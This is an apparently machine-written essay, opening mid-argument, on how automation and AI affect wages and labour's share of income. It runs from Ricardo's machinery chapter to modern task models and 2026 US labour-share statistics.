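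Halving the cost of a tenth of the tasks raises output by only 5%, so the wage falls by an eighth. The machines would have to cost a seventh or an eighth as much as labour to leave the wage unchanged, so workers are worse off when the machines save less money.

The table also reproduces much of the dispute between Ricardo and Wicksell. If the wage cannot fall, 23 people lose their jobs, gross produce drops from 1,000 to 919, and the owners' net produce rises from 400 to 459, as in Ricardo's chapter. If the wage can fall, everyone keeps a job and output rises, as Wicksell argued, but workers are poorer.

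Saving can reverse the wage loss. Before any capital is added, each machine earns its owner 31% more, which gives owners a reason to buy more machines. If they do so until the return on each machine is back to its old level, the wage ends up 15% higher than at the start. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this result for an economy in which capital does not become more expensive as firms use more of it. But capital has to grow by 72%, which would take about 18 years if it grew 3% a year faster than it otherwise would. The labour share stays at 50% throughout.

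In the model, only new tasks raise the labour share again. Suppose people take on enough new work to return I to 0.4, while output stays at 1,050. The labour share is then 60% again and the wage is 6.30, higher than before the machines arrived.

### Forerunners of the three effects

Ricardo's chapter on machinery loosely anticipates what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect, the loss of tasks to machines. Ricardo's owner has to convert £7,500 of the capital he uses to pay wages into a machine. In the task model, machines can become available without this conversion, and wages fall because people have fewer tasks. Ricardo's example of horses replacing farm workers is closer to the model, since the harvest grows while the demand for labour falls by half.

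Lower costs raise demand for the tasks that people still do, which economists call the productivity effect. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, this demand can come from larger sales in the industry that automates, as Say argued of printing, or from what customers do with the money they save, as McCulloch argued of cotton. Say and McCulloch expected demand for labour to recover fully, but in the task model it may not. Mill's objection that other trades cannot hire without more capital no longer appears in these models.

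The idea that new tasks bring labour back into production has the weakest classical parallel. Say counted the typefounders and bookbinders who owed their work to the printing press, and Marx counted people employed in telegraphs and photography. But they treated these as additional jobs and did not explain why people rather than more machines would do the new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks, so in their model these tasks raise the labour share as well as employment.

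The classical economists had some excuse for saying so little about new tasks. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks were not central to industrialisation before the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850, when factories began to employ more people in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Ricardo died in 1823, well before this change, but Marx had less reason to overlook it.

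### What economists dropped

In a model without a wages fund, building a machine does not use up food that workers need. This is reasonable for a rich country, where firms can borrow and food is a small part of output. But most task models also leave out the transition that Hicks studied, when people are building the new machines but few are in use. The table above, for example, compares settled positions and leaves out how workers get from one to the other.

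Modern models also usually hold the number of workers constant rather than letting population respond to wages, so a fall in the wage can last instead of ending when workers become scarcer. They usually omit land, whose owners received the gains from progress in Ricardo's theory of rent, or treat it as a kind of capital.

In place of the natural wage, economists use the marginal product of labour, as Wicksell did, or a bargain between employers and workers. Bargaining is the older idea, since Smith described it and Mill returned to it in 1869. It is easy to add to the task model. If employers pay only a fraction β of the marginal product, then

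w = β(1 − I)Y / L

With I at 0.5, a fall in β from 1 to 0.9 cuts the labour share from 50% to 45% without any new machine. It is therefore impossible to tell from the labour share alone whether workers have lost tasks or bargaining power.

The model has its own weakness in treating tasks as separable. EIG points out that tasks can be bottlenecks, filter for expertise or keep a worker motivated, and that firms may reorganise a whole job after automating part of it. If a machine drafts a contract in seconds but a lawyer still needs an hour to check it, the firm can produce at most one contract per lawyer per hour. The lawyer may therefore become more valuable, even though machines now do most of the work.

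### Acemoglu and Johnson on power

Acemoglu and Johnson use Ricardo's change of mind to criticise what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity always raises wages. In the second row of figures above, output per worker rises by 5% while the wage falls by an eighth. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages in the United States have often fallen as productivity rose since about 1980, a period of rapid automation in which many less educated workers' real pay declined.

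They think Ricardo paid too little attention to power, and they draw on the historian E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* to correct this. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Handloom weavers had chosen their own hours, but factory owners set the hours of the people who replaced them. The owners also agreed not to hire workers who had left another local mill. Marx had already presented much of this argument in his account of the factory.

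AI could repeat both parts of the story by taking over tasks and by making it cheaper for employers to monitor staff minute by minute, which would weaken the position of those who keep their jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson do not think either outcome is inevitable, because firms and governments choose which technologies to develop. They would like AI to give workers better information for solving problems and making decisions, which could create new tasks.

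Cotton spinning offered such a choice. The early jenny multiplied what a spinner could produce by hand, and a family could use one at home. The water frame replaced the spinner's skill and needed a factory. In 1780 a group of spinners complained to Parliament that the patent machines belonged mostly to the rich, while jennies belonged to the poor.

Acemoglu and Johnson's general point is persuasive, but the history supports it less firmly than they suggest. Handloom weavers lost much of their income before there were enough power looms to explain the loss. Acemoglu and Johnson's theory also implies that automation without new tasks should have reduced Britain's labour share before 1850, but by Crafts's estimates the share hardly changed. Their evidence about AI is also no longer recent, since they wrote in April 2024 and based their claim that firms had mainly used AI to automate partly on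 a 2022 study.

### Krugman on capital-biased change

In *Technology, Capital and Skills* (June 2026), the economist Paul Krugman puts Ricardo's view in modern terms. According to Krugman, Ricardo had concluded that the Industrial Revolution was bringing "capital-biased technological change", which reduces the demand for labour and increases the demand for capital, other things being equal. If the bias is strong enough, wages can fall even as national output rises.

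In the invented economy above, employers who could hire 100 people at a wage of 6 want only 77 once the machines are available, while each machine earns more than it did. This is capital bias in Krugman's sense, and it describes well why Ricardo's labourers were right to worry.

A fall in wages alongside rising output describes Wicksell's result, or the case of the horses, more exactly than Ricardo's main example, in which gross produce falls by half. The difference matters for policy because the winners can fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead only if output has risen.

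Krugman wrote that he had become somewhat less pessimistic about capital and labour than a few months before, or at least more sceptical of extreme scenarios. He was increasingly concerned about what AI would do to the rewards for many traditionally valuable skills. Ricardo's theory is of little use here because it treats workers as a single class. The weavers' experience is a better guide, since their earnings fell from well above those of factory workers to below them.

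### Imas on demand

The economist Alex Imas has revived the question of how strongly sales respond to price, which divided McCulloch from his critics. *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong* (2026), a summary of an April podcast interview, reports his view that this elasticity of demand decides whether firms that use AI will hire more people or downsize. Elasticity decided the same question in Ricardo's stocking trade.

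Measures of how many jobs AI could affect do not answer this question. In the best-known of them, which Imas discusses in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock (2023) estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of 19%. A worker whose tasks are highly exposed in this sense might lose his job or become much more productive at it. Printing exposed all of a copyist's work, and Say reckoned that the book trade ended up employing far more people.

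Elasticity is a better guide to particular industries than to the whole economy. Someone who spends less on software can spend more on something else. For workers in general, it matters more whether people or machines produce what customers buy with the savings. Imas thinks economists still have too little data on how tasks complement one another, which makes this hard to forecast.

He also worries that AI may improve faster than the economy can create other jobs and retrain people for them. Babbage had a similar concern. The British cotton industry took thirty years to make up for the weaving jobs it lost.

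Cheaper production helps customers only if competition brings prices down. Say assumed that no manufacturer could keep a process secret for long. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) covers a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, was less sure that this would hold for AI. He thought AI might become a cheap commodity whose benefits everyone shares, or might enrich the owners of a few companies.

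Suppose a task costs £20 when a person does it and £4 when AI does it. If AI companies compete, the price falls to about £4 and customers have £16 to spend on other things. If a single company controls the technology, it can charge £19, making a £15 profit and leaving customers with £1. The worker loses the task in both cases, but in the second, much less new spending creates other work unless the company's owners spend their profit.

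### If machines can do every task

The strongest reason to distrust the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is that displaced workers then could still find work that machines could not do. Spinners became weavers, and weavers' children became factory hands, clerks and railwaymen. Every classical argument for re-employment assumes that such work exists. Ricardo considered the alternative, machinery that does all the work, only in his letter to McCulloch.

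Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will reduce labour's share of income to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) examines their essay. The title refers to Thomas Piketty, the French economist who argued that capital's share tends to rise as capital accumulates. Albrecht writes that Trammell and Patel's argument depends partly on how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out.

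A very simple model shows why a labour share of zero need not mean a wage of zero. Suppose machines and people can both do everything, so that

Y = aK + bL

Each worker adds b to output however many machines there are, so the wage is b. If 100 workers each produce 6 units and the machines produce 400, labour's share is 60%. If the machines' output grows to 5,400, labour's share falls to 10%, but each worker still earns 6. The share approaches zero as machines multiply.

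Wages fall in such an economy if people and machines compete for something that neither can produce. On the hundred acres in the earlier example, a method that needed no labour lowered the wage because it used land that people could otherwise have farmed. People and AI might compete for electricity or building land in the same way. Ricardo's neglected theory of rent therefore becomes relevant again when machines can do all the work, because the owners of whatever remains scarce would collect much of the gain.

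A worker without capital who earns 6 units in an economy of 6,000 is no worse off than before, unless the owners of machines bid up the price of housing or other things in limited supply. But nobody would need his labour very much, and Acemoglu and Johnson's account of the 1820s suggests that workers with little bargaining power struggle to claim a share of growth.

The comparison can also encourage too much optimism, and some economists think that fears of a falling labour share are exaggerated. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that a dramatic and lasting fall is highly unlikely because displaced workers will not permanently leave the labour market. The paper may well be right about jobs, but its conclusion about income does not follow. In the second row of the table of tasks, labour's share has fallen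 by ten percentage points even though all 100 people have work.

### The American labour share

The share of income that goes to American workers is at or near its lowest recorded level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first reported 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, then 52.8%, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, the bureau gave a preliminary figure of 53.0% for the third quarter and called that the lowest in the series, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards after new national accounts came out in September. The next revision is due on 8 December.

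| Measure | Period | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-farm business | Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Non-farm business | First quarter of 2026, as first published | 53.7% |
| Non-farm business | Second quarter of 2026, before the revision | 52.8% |
| Non-farm business | Third quarter of 2026, preliminary | 53.0% |
| Employees' pay in the whole economy | Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

The figures for 1960 and early 2026 come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The 1960 figure is the highest in the series. The last row comes from International Business Times (2026), *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the country's income.

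The two measures differ because they cover different people and different parts of the economy. The Bureau's series covers non-farm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product, and leaves out government, non-profits and the value of living in one's own home. It also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour. The lower figure counts only employees' wages and benefits, and divides them by all income, including the earnings of the self-employed.

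Nobody can say exactly how much of self-employed people's earnings are wages. econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites his own income as a self-employed musician. If employees receive 50 out of every 100 dollars and the self-employed 10, the labour share is 50% if all of the 10 counts as profit and 60% if it all counts as wages. Smith had noticed the same difficulty with weavers who owned their yarn.

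Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, points out that the rest of the income includes depreciation, taxes on production, interest and rent as well as profit. Depreciation is especially important if firms are buying equipment that wears out quickly. Suppose workers receive 53 out of 100, and replacing worn-out equipment takes 15. Workers then receive 62% of the remaining 85. If depreciation rises to 20, they receive 66% of the remaining 80, although the published share is still 53%.

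Changes in how people report their income explain some of the recorded fall in labor's share of US income, but Barr said that a downward trend remains after researchers adjust for them, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* assumes a true fall of about five percentage points. It values each point at nearly $2,000 per worker and concludes that annual pay is roughly $10,000 lower than it would otherwise be.

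That calculation holds total income fixed. If the same changes that reduced labour's share also made the country richer, workers have lost less than $10,000 and may have lost nothing. For instance, a fall from 60% to 55% leaves the average wage unchanged if the same changes raise output per worker by 9%.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Most of the fall happened before generative AI came into wide use. Barr dated its start to 2001, and Phillips's chart shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. In the 2010s, the share was therefore usually at least nine percentage points below its 1960 level, out of a total fall of 13 points. AI could account for some of the rest, since Barr described the decline as faster after the pandemic and particularly steep over the past year.

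Other causes remain. GDN Online mentions weaker trade unions and the movement of well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad, with AI only a potential addition. Barr listed technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. In the formula above, such technology raises I and weaker bargaining power lowers β, so the labour share cannot show which of the two has changed.

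The return on capital does not settle the matter either. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that American companies outside finance have earned unusually high returns since the pandemic. In the task model, returns rise when machines take over tasks before owners have added enough capital. But they also rise when companies face less competition or can pay workers less, and the increase Feroli found began too early for AI to explain all of it.

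So far, AI seems to have had a small effect on jobs. In November, Barr saw "relatively little displacement", though he thought AI might already be replacing younger and less experienced workers in some industries. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 managers in four countries in which more than 90% reported no effect of AI on employment and a similar share reported no change in productivity. But the report dates from February, and surveys of firms' expectations pointed to larger effects over the next three years.

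American pay has also continued to rise, though slowly. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation grew by 1.0%, while output per hour grew by 2.1%. If the prices of what businesses sell had risen as fast as consumer prices, this difference would have reduced the labour share by about 0.6 percentage points that year.

Fortune reports that economists at the Bank of America Institute see a pattern like that of the Industrial Revolution, when factory owners grew rich and wages stagnated. The comparison with this period, known as Engels' pause, holds for profits. But historians still disagree about whether Britain's labour share fell at all, so the fall in the American labour share is better documented than the British episode used to explain it.

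If AI were already automating a large part of the economy at much lower cost, productivity should be growing unusually fast. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but quarterly figures are erratic. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.
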